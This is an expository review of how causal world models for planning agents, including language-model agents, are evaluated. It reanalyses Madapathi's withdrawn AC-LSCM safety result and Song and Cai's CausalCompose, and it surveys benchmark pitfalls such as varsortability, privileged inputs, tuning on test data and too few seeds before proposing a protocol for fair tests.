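*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) studies agents that simulate each possible action and reject those that seem unsafe. Its causal world model is called AC-LSCM (Action-Conditioned Latent Structural Causal Model). The first version of the preprint reported that an agent using AC-LSCM broke a safety rule in 0.5% of cases, compared with 18% for an agent using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi has now withdrawn this claim of a 36-fold improvement, for two reasons.

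One reason is that AC-LSCM had learned no causal structure. In the first version of the paper, the true graph had eight arrows and the learned graph had none, but the paper described this difference of eight arrows as a sign of precise learning. When Madapathi repeated the experiments, the model learned an empty graph in every run on all five types of graph, including one with 56 arrows.

The training method explains how this happened. Each arrow started exactly at the threshold for keeping it, and two penalties pushed it down. The data should have pushed useful arrows back up, but the mask was soft during training, so it could let through part of an input. If it let through 10%, the network could multiply that input by ten and predict as well as before, so the data did little to counter the penalties. For testing, the method rounded every arrow below the threshold down to zero, which left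 each variable's prediction depending only on the action.

The other reason is that the task didn't require causal structure. Every action set either the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model only had to know that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2. The unsafe values ran from 1.6 to 2.5, while the actions in the training data stayed between −1.5 and 1.5. The transformer had failed to extrapolate to the larger values. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the training range, the transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

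Two other unstructured models had also done badly in the original test, with violation rates of 24% and 50% in the repeated experiments. This was because the scoring mistakenly applied the planner's safety rule to their latent values, which didn't correspond to the real variables. When the planner applied the rule to their predictions of the real variables, neither model caused any violations.

### A task that depends on indirect effects

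The new version replaces these experiments with ones on seven randomly generated SCMs, five with 10 variables and two with 20. At each step, a variable's next value depends on the current values of its causes, plus noise. The model observes every variable with some measurement error. The training data contain 10,000 steps, and in about half of them a random intervention sets one randomly chosen variable. There are no hidden confounders and the actions vary freely, so any advantage for causal structure must come from modularity. Madapathi expects modularity to matter most when data are scarce or actions are unfamiliar.

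The agent chooses from six actions in each of 300 episodes per environment:

1. The world model predicts the three steps that would follow each action.
2. The planner discards any action that would push the safety variable over its limit.
3. If no action remains, the agent declines to act.
4. Otherwise, it takes the action with the best predicted effect on the goal variable.

The safety and goal variables are chosen by a fixed rule. The safety variable is the one with the most direct and indirect causes, and the goal variable is the one with the second most, so the planner has to follow effects through the graph. In a quarter of the episodes every action is unsafe, so the agent should decline. In the rest, at least one safe action reaches the goal.

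Some violations are unavoidable because of noise, and some environments are more dangerous than others. Madapathi therefore compares each agent with two references. An oracle plans with the true equations, and a "no-model" planner assumes that nothing will change. If v is an agent's violation rate, its excess violation score is

(v − v_oracle) / (v_no-model − v_oracle).

The score is 0 for an agent as safe as the oracle and 1 for one no safer than the no-model planner. In one environment, the oracle's violation rate was 3.7%, the no-model planner's was 37.7% and AC-LSCM's was 7.6%, so its score was (7.6 − 3.7)/(37.7 − 3.7), or about 0.11.

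AC-LSCM has one small network per variable and learns a mask for each network's inputs. When an action sets a variable, the model uses the new value directly instead of predicting it. In the main "factored" version, the model's variables are the observed variables. The three unstructured baselines are a VAE, a recurrent model in the style of the Dreamer agents, and a small transformer. They receive the action as an ordinary input and have to learn what it does.

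This difference could give AC-LSCM an advantage unrelated to its graph. The baselines receive a 0 for every variable that the action doesn't set, so setting a variable to 0.01 gives them almost the same input as leaving it alone, even though the results may be very different. To correct for this, Madapathi also tests the baselines with a wrapper. The baseline predicts the next state as if there were no action, and the wrapper then overwrites the variables that the action sets. The wrapper gives every model the correct meaning of an action but no information about how the variables affect one another.

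### What the learned graph added

Madapathi trained 408 models, usually with three random seeds per environment. The table gives the average excess violation scores. Some tests used actions that set two variables at once, which no training action did. In the "all arrows" version of AC-LSCM, every variable can influence every other.

| World model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
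|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-LSCM, learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| AC-LSCM, true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| AC-LSCM, all arrows | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VAE | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| VAE with wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Recurrent model with wrapper | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Transformer with wrapper | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

AC-LSCM recovered the true graph exactly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed two to four of the 56 or 66 arrows and added no false ones. Among the learned-graph and unstructured models, it had the best average safety score in all four tests. It reached the goal in 73% of the 10-variable episodes, out of a possible 75%, so it didn't achieve its safety score by declining to act more often.

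For familiar actions, though, the safety advantage was small. On the 10-variable graphs, AC-LSCM was safer than the VAE with the wrapper in only 8 of 15 paired runs, which Madapathi describes as within the noise. Over the five graphs, the published violation rates average 14.0% for AC-LSCM, 15.1% for the VAE with the wrapper, 8.6% for the oracle and 33.5% for the no-model planner.

The gap on the 20-variable graphs, 0.41 against 0.53 for the best baseline, is also less impressive than it looks, because almost all of it came from one of the two graphs. On that graph, the violation rate was 21.3% for AC-LSCM and 23.8% for the recurrent model with the wrapper. The two references there were only 11.3 points apart, so dividing by that distance turned 2.5 points into a difference of 0.22 in the score. On the other graph, the rates were nearly equal, at 14.9% and 15.1%.

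The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables. On the 10-variable graphs, AC-LSCM was safer than the VAE with the wrapper in 13 of 15 paired runs and safer than every other baseline in at least 14. Modularity predicts this result, because a model with a separate mechanism for each variable can combine the effects of two interventions that appeared only separately in training. But the wrapper alone lowered the VAE's score from 0.40 to 0.28, about half the distance to AC-LSCM's 0.18. Much of the apparent benefit of causal structure in this test therefore came from information about what an action does.

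The version with all arrows helps isolate the effect of the graph, because it has the same separate networks as the sparse version and treats actions the same way. It scored about the same as the VAE with the wrapper in three of the four tests. The sparse graph lowered the score for two-variable actions from 0.27 to 0.18 on the smaller graphs and from 0.53 to 0.40 on the larger ones. In these tests, separate networks without a sparse graph did little better than an unstructured model that had the correct meaning of an action.

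### Lower error without much more safety

AC-LSCM outperformed the baselines much more consistently on prediction than on safety. Its three-step prediction error was lower than the corresponding baseline's in all 396 paired comparisons, including those where the baseline's agent was safer. With the wrapper, the VAE and the recurrent model both had an average error of 0.011 on the 10-variable graphs, but their excess violation scores were 0.31 and 0.38.

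The same thing happened with only 500 steps of training data. The VAE without the wrapper had 2.5 times AC-LSCM's prediction error, but it scored 0.32 on one-variable actions, compared with 0.31 for AC-LSCM. The prediction error covers all the variables, while the planner discards an action only if the predicted value of a single variable exceeds its limit. If the limit is 0.9, predicting 0.2 when the true value is 0.5 does no harm, but predicting 0.88 when it is 0.92 lets an unsafe action through.

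At that data size, AC-LSCM had not removed any arrows, so its lower prediction error can't have come from a learned graph. Madapathi attributes the lower error to the separate networks and the built-in meaning of actions. With 2,000 steps, AC-LSCM found the exact graph in all three environments tested and predicted more accurately than any baseline trained on 10,000 steps. This supports the claim that modular models need less data, at least when the environment has the structure they assume.

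Even with the true graph, the agent fell well short of the oracle, with scores of 0.24 and 0.34 for one-variable actions. The remaining errors came from imperfectly learned mechanisms and from noise in the observed starting state, which the oracle also faced. The planner did not account for uncertainty. One that kept further from the safety limit when its predictions were less certain might be safer with any of these models, and Madapathi notes that such a planner might also change the models' ranking.

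### A graph over the wrong variables

The results reversed when AC-LSCM had to learn its own variables. In this "latent" version, an encoder compresses the observations into as many latent numbers as there are variables, and an action on variable 3, for example, sets latent number 3. But nothing in training makes latent number 3 represent variable 3, which is the identifiability problem from the two-cart example. This version had the worst scores in the study, 0.68 with 10 variables and 0.90 with 20. Its graphs averaged 7.9 errors with 10 variables and 62 with 20.

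Adding the wrapper to the latent version halved its score on the smaller graphs from 0.68 to 0.34, so misdirected actions caused much of the damage. Allowing all arrows between the latent variables, without the wrapper, lowered the score to 0.35, so the sparse graph also contributed. The sparsity penalty therefore did harm when the model had the wrong variables, despite helping when it had the right ones.

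Madapathi also tried adding counterfactual data, which pair each step with its outcome under a different action. These data didn't help the factored version on the smaller graphs, but on the larger ones they lowered its score from 0.41 to 0.33. They didn't clearly help the baselines. A latent model with all arrows and counterfactual data had the lowest score for one-variable actions on the smaller graphs, 0.20. The factored version scored 0.25, though its prediction error was slightly lower.

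How the factored model represents an intervention mattered much less. When Madapathi replaced the built-in rule, so that each variable's network had to learn to output the value set by the action, the score changed only from 0.25 to 0.26. As long as the action reached the right variable, the network could learn to output that value without the rule.

These environments suit AC-LSCM unusually well. They have few variables, effects that always take one step, simple added noise and actions with known targets. The mechanisms also stay the same between training and testing, so only the combination of actions is new. Neither the oracle nor the no-model planner is a learned agent, although the preprint calls both "model-free". So the study can compare a causal world model with unstructured ones, but it can't show whether either kind is better than a model-free agent trained on the same data.

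### When theory favours the causal model

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, by Xinyuan Song and Zekun Cai, applies causal models to language-model agents that work with several connected modules, such as the payment and delivery modules of an online shop.

The theorems quantify the error that confounding can cause when such an agent relies on an ordinary predictive model. If confounding shifts the average prediction by b, the model's mean squared error is at least b² higher than a correct causal model's. In the earlier example of the expert who always chose A = U, the ordinary model predicted 6 when the true average was 2, so b was 4 and the extra error was 16. As the bias spreads to other modules, each causal link along the way multiplies it by the link's strength. A link of strength 0.5 would reduce the bias to 2 and the extra error to 4. Two paths with strengths of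 0.5 and −0.5 would cancel the bias.

A learned causal model also makes mistakes, so it wins only if they are smaller than the bias it avoids. Suppose the downstream bias is 2 and three modules affect the outcome with strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If each module's mechanism has a mean squared error of at most ε, the guarantee requires

2² > ε(1 + 0.5 + 0.5)²,

so ε must be below 1. A further theorem covers errors that pass through the modules repeatedly. If each pass multiplies an error by 0.5, new errors accumulate to at most twice their original size. At 0.9 they can reach ten times that size, and at 1 or more they can grow without limit.

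The guarantee also requires the model to include every true causal link. Song and Cai's proposed method, CausalCompose, looks for actions in one module that produce a response in another. If each trial reveals a true link with probability 0.2, their bound implies that 27 trials per link are enough to find all ten links with 95% probability.

But the bound doesn't cover false links. The theorem covers a rule that accepts a link after one successful match, so more trials also make a coincidental match more likely. If unrelated events matched in 2% of trials, a false link would have a 42% chance of acceptance after 27 trials and an 87% chance after 100. The method could connect every module to every other and still meet the guarantee of eventually finding every true link. CausalCompose does check whether responses recur with a consistent direction and delay, but the theorem doesn't cover these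 checks. A confounder could also produce a consistent pattern, which the method could mistake for a causal link because it treats logged actions as interventions.

In a synthetic environment, increasing the confounding from 0 to 1 raised the unstructured model's squared error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true graph stayed at about 0.04. The predicted effect of longer causal chains was less clear. The gap between the two models' errors was 3.4 with a chain of length 1, 4.1 with length 4, 3.3 with length 6 and 4.2 with length 8.

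### Language-model agents and the true graph

The theorems and synthetic tests concern prediction error, but Song and Cai also measured task success in ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks through text, and τ-bench, where it uses software tools to help shop or airline customers. CausalCompose learns links between modules and combines them with predictions for each module. It can also control the agent's choices by checking whether an action's prerequisites are met, predicting its effects, prompting a revision if something is wrong, and comparing the prediction with the result.

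The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The "sequence model" predicts from past trajectories without causal structure, and the "correlation model" uses statistical associations.

| Agent | ALFWorld | τ-bench shop | τ-bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit world model | 41.79 | 38.10 | 18.19 |
| Sequence model | 37.31 | 33.33 | 33.33 |
| Correlation model | 35.07 | 43.94 | 21.86 |
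| True causal graph | 42.54 | 52.38 | 23.81 |
| CausalCompose | 49.55 | 54.86 | 39.05 |

CausalCompose did best in all three columns. On ALFWorld's 134 tasks, the agent with the true graph completed 57 and the agent without an explicit world model completed 56. On the airline tasks, the agent with the true graph did worse than the one with the sequence model. CausalCompose had to discover its links from data, so its lead over the true graph can't come from having a more accurate graph. The lead more likely comes from how it turns the graph into checks, warnings and feedback.

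Small differences in the table are hard to interpret. Many of the τ-bench results are multiples of 1/21, such as 33.33% (7/21), 38.10% (8/21) and 52.38% (11/21), so each domain probably had only 21 tasks, though the preprint doesn't state the number. One task would then be worth nearly five percentage points, and the true graph's deficit on the airline tasks would be two tasks. Results that don't fit this pattern may be averages over several runs. CausalCompose's 49.55% on ALFWorld may also be an average, because it would be 66.4 of the 134 tasks, while all the other ALFWorld results correspond to whole numbers of tasks. Song and Cai themselves warn against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings.

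A separate test changed how τ-bench agents received causal information. When the current goal was not highlighted, the agent completed 45% of the tasks with either the true graph or a discovered one. Highlighting the goal, with the graphs unchanged, raised success to 75% with the true graph and 60% with the discovered one. The agent benefited from the better graph only when the goal was highlighted, and highlighting had a larger effect overall than the choice of graph.

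The published comparison doesn't include an agent that received the highlighted goal without a causal graph. Such an agent might also have improved, since a reminder of the goal could help it stay on task even without causal knowledge. The wording of the prompt also seems to matter. Two variants of the system that, judging by their labels, differ only in the prompt completed 38.57% and 27.81% of the airline tasks.

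The graph had a more direct effect on API-Bank, another set of tasks with software tools. Success rose from 3.61% with the sequence model to 4.64% with a discovered graph and 5.67% with the true one. The theory predicts this order, but even the best agent failed at more than 94% of the tasks. On ScienceWorld, which sets simple science problems in a text environment, the causal agent's score rose from 14.80 to 17.67 while calls to the language model fell by 42%. A causal model may therefore reduce an agent's wasted steps even when it improves the final result only slightly.

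## How tests on small environments mislead, and what a fair test needs

Sceptics argue that many published comparisons could not have settled the question, whichever method won. Researchers who propose a causal method usually also build the environment, choose the shift and decide what each competing agent observes, and any of these choices can determine the result. Defenders of these tests reply that only an artificial environment has a known causal graph and lets researchers check what would have happened after a different action.

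Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider synthetic tests necessary but not sufficient for evaluating causal machine learning in general. A person either receives a vaccine or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, and no real dataset can show whether a counterfactual prediction was right. A simulator can repeat the same event with the same noise and a different action. It also lets researchers change one property, such as the amount of confounding, and hold everything else fixed. Poinsot and colleagues concede that researchers tend to design experiments that favour their own methods, and that a simulation contains only what its designers knew how to model.

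Some researchers compromise by fitting a generative model to real data and using it as a simulator. Poinsot and colleagues examined one such tool, RealCause. They reproduced its published error of 0.17 in estimating an average treatment effect of 4.02. When they changed only the random seed, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. When they kept one seed and changed the version of the dataset, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. A method under test could also rank best with one seed and among the worst with another. A simulator fitted to real data therefore still needs to be checked.

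### Environments that match the model

A causal model has an advantage in any environment that fits its assumptions. If the true equations are sparse and add simple noise, a model restricted to equations of that form has less to learn than a general network. Madapathi acknowledges that AC-LSCM had this advantage.

Every link in the hidden graphs of AC-LSCM's test environments had a strength between 0.5 and 2, ignoring sign, while the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Setting a cause to 1 through the weakest possible link moves its effect by about 0.46 if the other causes are at zero, several times the noise. The graphs had no faint links to miss, which helps explain why AC-LSCM recovered all five of the smaller graphs exactly. Madapathi also excluded any action whose true outcome fell within 0.1 of the safety limit or the goal threshold. This keeps noise from determining which actions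 count as safe, but it also removes the close calls, where a small prediction error is most likely to change the agent's choice.

Deliberately breaking a model's assumptions can reveal tolerances and biases that a test satisfying all of them would miss. Poinsot and colleagues did this with the causal normalizing flow of Javaloy and colleagues, which requires smooth, invertible equations. When they violated that requirement by passing the noise through a wave-shaped or piecewise linear function, the flow's counterfactual errors did not rise significantly. In another test they used two causal models that produce identical observations but different counterfactuals. The flow consistently settled on the same one and made large errors whenever the other was true. The theory implies that the flow can't tell the two apart, but it doesn't predict that the flow would consistently settle on the same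 one.

### How variance gives away the causal order

Simulated data can also contain clues that real data lack. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found one in the standard way of testing causal discovery. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) Take a chain of three variables:

X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂, X₃ = X₂ + N₃,

where the three noise terms are independent and each has variance 1. Each variable inherits the variance of its cause and adds its own noise, so the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who sorts the variables by variance gets the causal order without any causal reasoning.

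Reisach and colleagues measure the strength of this clue with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. The chain has three directed paths, X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃ and X₁ to X₃. Variance rises along all of them, so varsortability is 1. Suppose all three variables are lengths in metres and somebody records X₁ in centimetres instead. Its variance becomes 10,000, only the path from X₂ to X₃ still rises, and varsortability falls to 1/3. Sorting by variance now puts X₁ last, even though the causes haven't changed.

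In the linear simulations that Reisach and colleagues studied, varsortability averaged above 0.94. In a real dataset on signalling between proteins it was 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. The researchers also built a naive method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and then regresses each one on those before it, dropping weak links. On the simulated data it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known methods that learn a graph by gradually adjusting the strengths of its links. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse after the researchers rescaled every variable to have variance 1, so much of their apparent accuracy had come from the scale of the data.

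Rescaling doesn't remove every clue, because it leaves correlations unchanged. In the chain above, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, between X₁ and X₂, and 2/√6, or about 0.82, between X₂ and X₃. Correlations grow along the chain because each variable's own noise makes up a shrinking share of its variance. Reisach and colleagues show that when the links and noise of a chain come from the same random distributions, choosing the direction in which correlations grow as the causal direction is more accurate than guessing.

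World models are partly protected from having the scale of the data give away the causal graph, because an arrow from one time step to the next can only point forwards. But scale can still reveal which arrows exist. Reisach and colleagues cite a climate competition in which the size of ordinary regression coefficients indicated where the causal links were, and plain regression on the raw data outperformed causal discovery algorithms. A study that reports an accurate learned graph should therefore show how well a simple regression does on the same data, before and after rescaling.

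### A shortcut that only one agent can see

Researchers often create a distribution shift by adding an input that is useful during training but unreliable in the test. Study A in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that includes new experiments, does this with CartPole, a task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Four variables describe the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. The study added eight inputs that encoded the best action during training and became pure noise in the test.

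Both agents learned with PPO. The standard agent received all 12 inputs, and the causal agent received only the four physical ones. The table gives their average scores.

| Pole | Standard, training | Standard, test | Causal, training | Causal, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Twice as long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Three times as heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

By these figures, the standard agent lost between 95% and 97% of its performance, though the survey gives the loss as 96–97% in one passage and 94–97% in another. The causal agent lost nothing because the only things that changed were inputs it never received, so its test conditions were the same as its training conditions.

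The study confirms that a hidden input can't mislead an agent. It doesn't show that a causal method can work out which inputs to hide, because the researchers specified them. It also doesn't test causal world models, because neither agent had a world model. An agent that received all 12 inputs and had to find the misleading eight would have been a more informative comparison. So would a standard agent trained with noise in place of the shortcut in one of its four domains, because it would then have had a reason to rely on the pole.

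An agent can have a small performance gap because it does equally poorly in all conditions. The main score reported by da Costa Cunha and colleagues is "gap reduction", the share of the standard agent's drop in performance that the causal agent avoids. It was 99.8% with the heavy pole, but in training conditions with that pole, the causal agent scored 346 and the standard agent 490.

A different shift could have reversed the result. Suppose one of the eight extra inputs had measured a wind that was absent in training and strong in the test. An agent limited to four fixed inputs could not have used that measurement, but an agent with access to all the inputs could have learned to use it if its training had included varied winds. In the disease example too, the causal predictor won after some changes and lost after others. A result on a single shift chosen by a method's designers is therefore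 weak evidence of robustness in general.

### Information that only the causal method receives

Study C in the same survey tests learning from logged decisions that a hidden variable influenced. In one task, a doctor chooses doses using a biased estimate of a patient's sensitivity. The data also contain a proxy, a noisy but unbiased measurement of that sensitivity. Only the causal policy receives this proxy. Over three tasks, the causal policy earned an average of 0.712 and the standard policy 0.432, an improvement of 65%.

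The causal policy was trained by ordinary imitation, with the proxy as an extra input. If the standard policy had also received the proxy, the two policies would have been the same. The 65% figure measures how useful the proxy is, and an engineer would have included the proxy even without an interest in causality.

In Study B, the hidden variable stays fixed during each episode and the agent receives noisy hints about it. The causal agent has a recurrent network that infers the variable from everything seen so far, and this network is trained on the variable's true values. The standard agent has no memory and never receives the true value. The causal agent succeeded 98.7% of the time on average, and the standard agent 74.7%. An ordinary agent with memory, trained with the same labels, might have closed much of that gap. In three of the four environments, the causal agent also slightly outperformed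 a reference agent that was told the hidden variable, which suggests that differences of about a point reflect training luck or design rather than causal knowledge.

Privileged information can be harder to spot. The first version of Madapathi's study claimed a 36-fold safety gain, which has since been withdrawn. In that version, only AC-LSCM was trained on the true, noise-free states that would have followed a different action. The new version gives counterfactual outcomes to every model or to none.

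### Two changes at once

Comparing a causal world model only with a model-free agent overstates the benefit of the causal graph, because the difference in scores also includes the benefit of prediction. In the test with larger goals on Ding and colleagues' door-unlocking task, for example, GRADER outscored the model-free agent SAC by 81.7 points. A version of GRADER with every possible arrow in its graph outscored SAC by about 53 points, so the sparse graph added only about 28.

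Extra training can also raise scores without any help from a causal model. In Study D, da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained agents on clean images and then added visual distractions. They report that their causal method improved the agent's score in a car-racing game from −43.0 to −13.1, which they describe as a 69% gain, but the second score came after 10,000 further training steps on the distracting images. They list ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network as a baseline, but the main results don't include its scores, so the gain could come from the extra training alone.

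### Tuning on the shifted data

Every learning method has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate or the penalty on each causal link. Researchers choose them by trying several values and keeping the best. If they compare the values on the shifted data, they have used the test to design the agent.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much this matters in image classification. It compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, trying 20 settings for each method in each test. One of the eight methods was invariant risk minimization, a form of the invariant prediction described earlier. One of the datasets, Colored MNIST, contains handwritten digits whose colour also predicts the label, but differently in each domain. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training and invariant risk minimization on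 Colored MNIST under three ways of choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A whole training domain left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The causally motivated method leads by almost 12 points when settings are chosen using data from the test domain, but the two methods are about equal when settings are chosen using held-out examples from the training domains. This is probably because colour improves accuracy in the training domains, so settings that let the network use it score better on those held-out examples. Only testing on the shifted data shows that a strong penalty on such features would have helped, so a user who doesn't know what the new domain will look like can't choose settings on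 that basis.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes a method should also specify how to choose its settings and label any result that used test data. This applies to causal discovery too, because choosing a threshold to match the true graph, as in one of the scores for CDL, uses the correct answer to choose a setting.

A comparison can also mislead when one model gets more development work than the others. Madapathi reports that nobody tuned any model on the agents' task. But Madapathi redesigned how the causal model, AC-LSCM, learns its graph after the first version failed, changing the starting values, the mask and the strength of the sparsity penalty. The baselines kept their original settings.

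### Three seeds and five graphs

Training involves chance, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds. Suppose two methods are equally good, and one wins on all three seeds. For a given seed, each method has a probability of ½ of winning. The probability that one of them wins all three is

2 × (½)³ = 0.25.

Even if two methods didn't differ, one would beat the other on all three seeds a quarter of the time (two-sided sign test, p = 0.25).

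More runs can help less than they appear to. On the five smaller graphs, AC-LSCM was safer than the best baseline in 13 of 15 paired runs when actions set two variables. If those were 15 independent trials, the p-value would be about 0.007. But they come from three seeds on each of five graphs. If a graph happens to suit AC-LSCM, it is likely to suit it with every seed. When each graph has m runs and results on the same graph have a correlation of ρ, n runs carry about as much information as

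n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 15 runs, m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, that is 7.5, and as ρ approaches 1 it falls to 5.

For a claim about graphs in general, each graph should count once. If the causal model wins on all five graphs, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, the lowest possible with five. With only the two larger graphs, the lowest possible is 0.5. Madapathi's 396 comparisons of prediction error also rest on only seven graphs. AC-LSCM won on all seven, which gives a p-value of about 0.016. This is reasonably good evidence for better prediction, but much weaker than 396 independent comparisons would provide.

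Deep reinforcement learning studies in general also use too few training runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that three to ten runs per task are typical. They trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked what researchers would have concluded from smaller samples. Reliable comparisons of median scores needed between 50 and 100 runs. For one algorithm, SPR, using five runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its 0.08 advantage over a competing algorithm. Some papers had also reported the best score reached during training instead of the final score, which alone could make a weaker algorithm look stronger.

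Since 100 runs usually take too much compute, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible values. They also prefer the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it is less affected by a few extreme results than an ordinary mean and varies less between samples than a median. They calculate the range by repeatedly resampling the existing runs, but warn that with only three runs it is too narrow. For a claim about causal graphs, the resampling should draw whole graphs, because redrawing individual runs would again treat three seeds on one graph as separate evidence.

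Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because such tests turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. The sign test is still useful before an experiment begins, to check whether even a perfect result would be weak evidence. If it would be, the experiment needs more graphs.

### Larger and physical test beds

Ke and colleagues built their block environments because most existing ones have a single fixed causal graph and mix several difficulties. If an agent fails, researchers can't tell whether the cause was the number of variables, a long causal chain or a hidden confounder. The chemistry environment separates these difficulties. The physics environment is less flexible, because the order of the blocks' weights determines its graph. In both, every object is visible in a clean image of 50 by 50 pixels, so agents don't face the problems of recovering state from real camera images.

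CausalWorld simulates a robot that moves blocks, which is closer to a practical task. Experimenters can intervene on properties such as an object's mass, size or colour, so they can test several kinds of distribution shift. But contacts between the robot's fingers and the blocks form and break, so it is harder to tell whether a model has learned the right causal graph.

Physical devices include complications that no programmer chose to add. Gamella and colleagues found that state recovery failed in a light tunnel, one of a set of devices called causal chambers. Their experiment had no agent pursuing a goal, but a chamber could test robust action if an agent had to reach a target reading while somebody changed a filter or a light source.

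Newer test beds leave the same gap. The 11 environments in da Costa Cunha and colleagues' survey run on widely used software, and each isolates a difficulty, such as a hidden confounder or a distracting background. But most are very small, including a four-by-four grid and several one-step decisions, and they don't offer a large family of random graphs. *CausalARC* (Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli, 2025) controls the causal structure more fully. Each of its grid puzzles has a complete structural causal model, which is used to generate ordinary examples, interventions and exact counterfactuals. The performance of language models varied widely between tasks. But the models answer puzzles instead of acting in an environment that changes in response, so CausalARC can't show whether causal knowledge improves an agent's behaviour.

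### A protocol for a fair test

No single study described so far avoids all these faults, although Madapathi's second version comes close. A fair test could combine its controls with a model-free agent and many more graphs:

1. **Agents.** Train a model-free agent, an unstructured world model and a causal world model. Give them the same observations, the same knowledge of what actions do and the same number of recorded steps. If the causal model needs extra interventions to find its graph, the others receive those data too.
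2. **Graphs.** Train the causal model with the true graph, a learned graph, a corrupted graph and all arrows present. For the corrupted version, add and remove a fixed share of arrows, such as 10% and then 30%.
3. **Training data.** Repeat the comparison with mostly expert actions and with more random ones. Ghosh found that random actions improved graphs and predictions separately, so σ must be the same for every agent in a comparison.
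4. **Tuning.** Try the same number of settings for each agent and choose among them using only training environments.
5. **Shifts.** Before training, write down several shifts and which agent should do best under each. Include an irrelevant variable moving far from its usual range, one mechanism changing, two familiar actions occurring together and the sensors becoming noisier.
6. **Controls.** Include shifts where sparse structure shouldn't help, such as changes to every mechanism at once, and some environments in which everything influences everything else.
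7. **Measures.** Report reward and safety violations before and after each shift, as well as prediction error.

Each comparison between agents then has a specific meaning:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Unstructured world model and model-free agent | The value of predicting the environment |
| Causal model with all arrows and unstructured world model | The value of a separate network for each variable |
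| True graph and all arrows | The value of correct sparse structure |
| True graph and learned graph | The cost of errors in causal discovery |
| Corrupted graph and all arrows | The harm from imposing a wrong graph |

If corrupting the graph doesn't change the agent's behaviour, the agent's success probably doesn't depend on the graph. If the true graph helps and the learned one doesn't, causal discovery is the weak point. If the unstructured model matches the causal one when trained on more varied data, a designer can use either the varied data or the graph, whichever is easier to obtain.

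Twenty randomly generated graphs would be a reasonable minimum. If the causal model truly does better on 80% of graphs, it has about an 80% chance of winning on at least 15 of the 20, which gives a p-value of 0.04 or lower. With six versions of the agents, three seeds and two levels of σ, the experiment needs 720 training runs. Madapathi trained 408 models, so this is feasible for small environments.

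Poinsot and colleagues recommend starting with a simple case and adding one complication at a time, such as a hidden confounder or a smaller dataset. They also ask researchers to publish exactly how they generate their environments, since an average over many graphs depends on which kinds of graph are common. Researchers could then apply the same seven steps to images and finally to a physical device, where they can no longer check counterfactuals but can still intervene and measure whether the agent reaches its goal.
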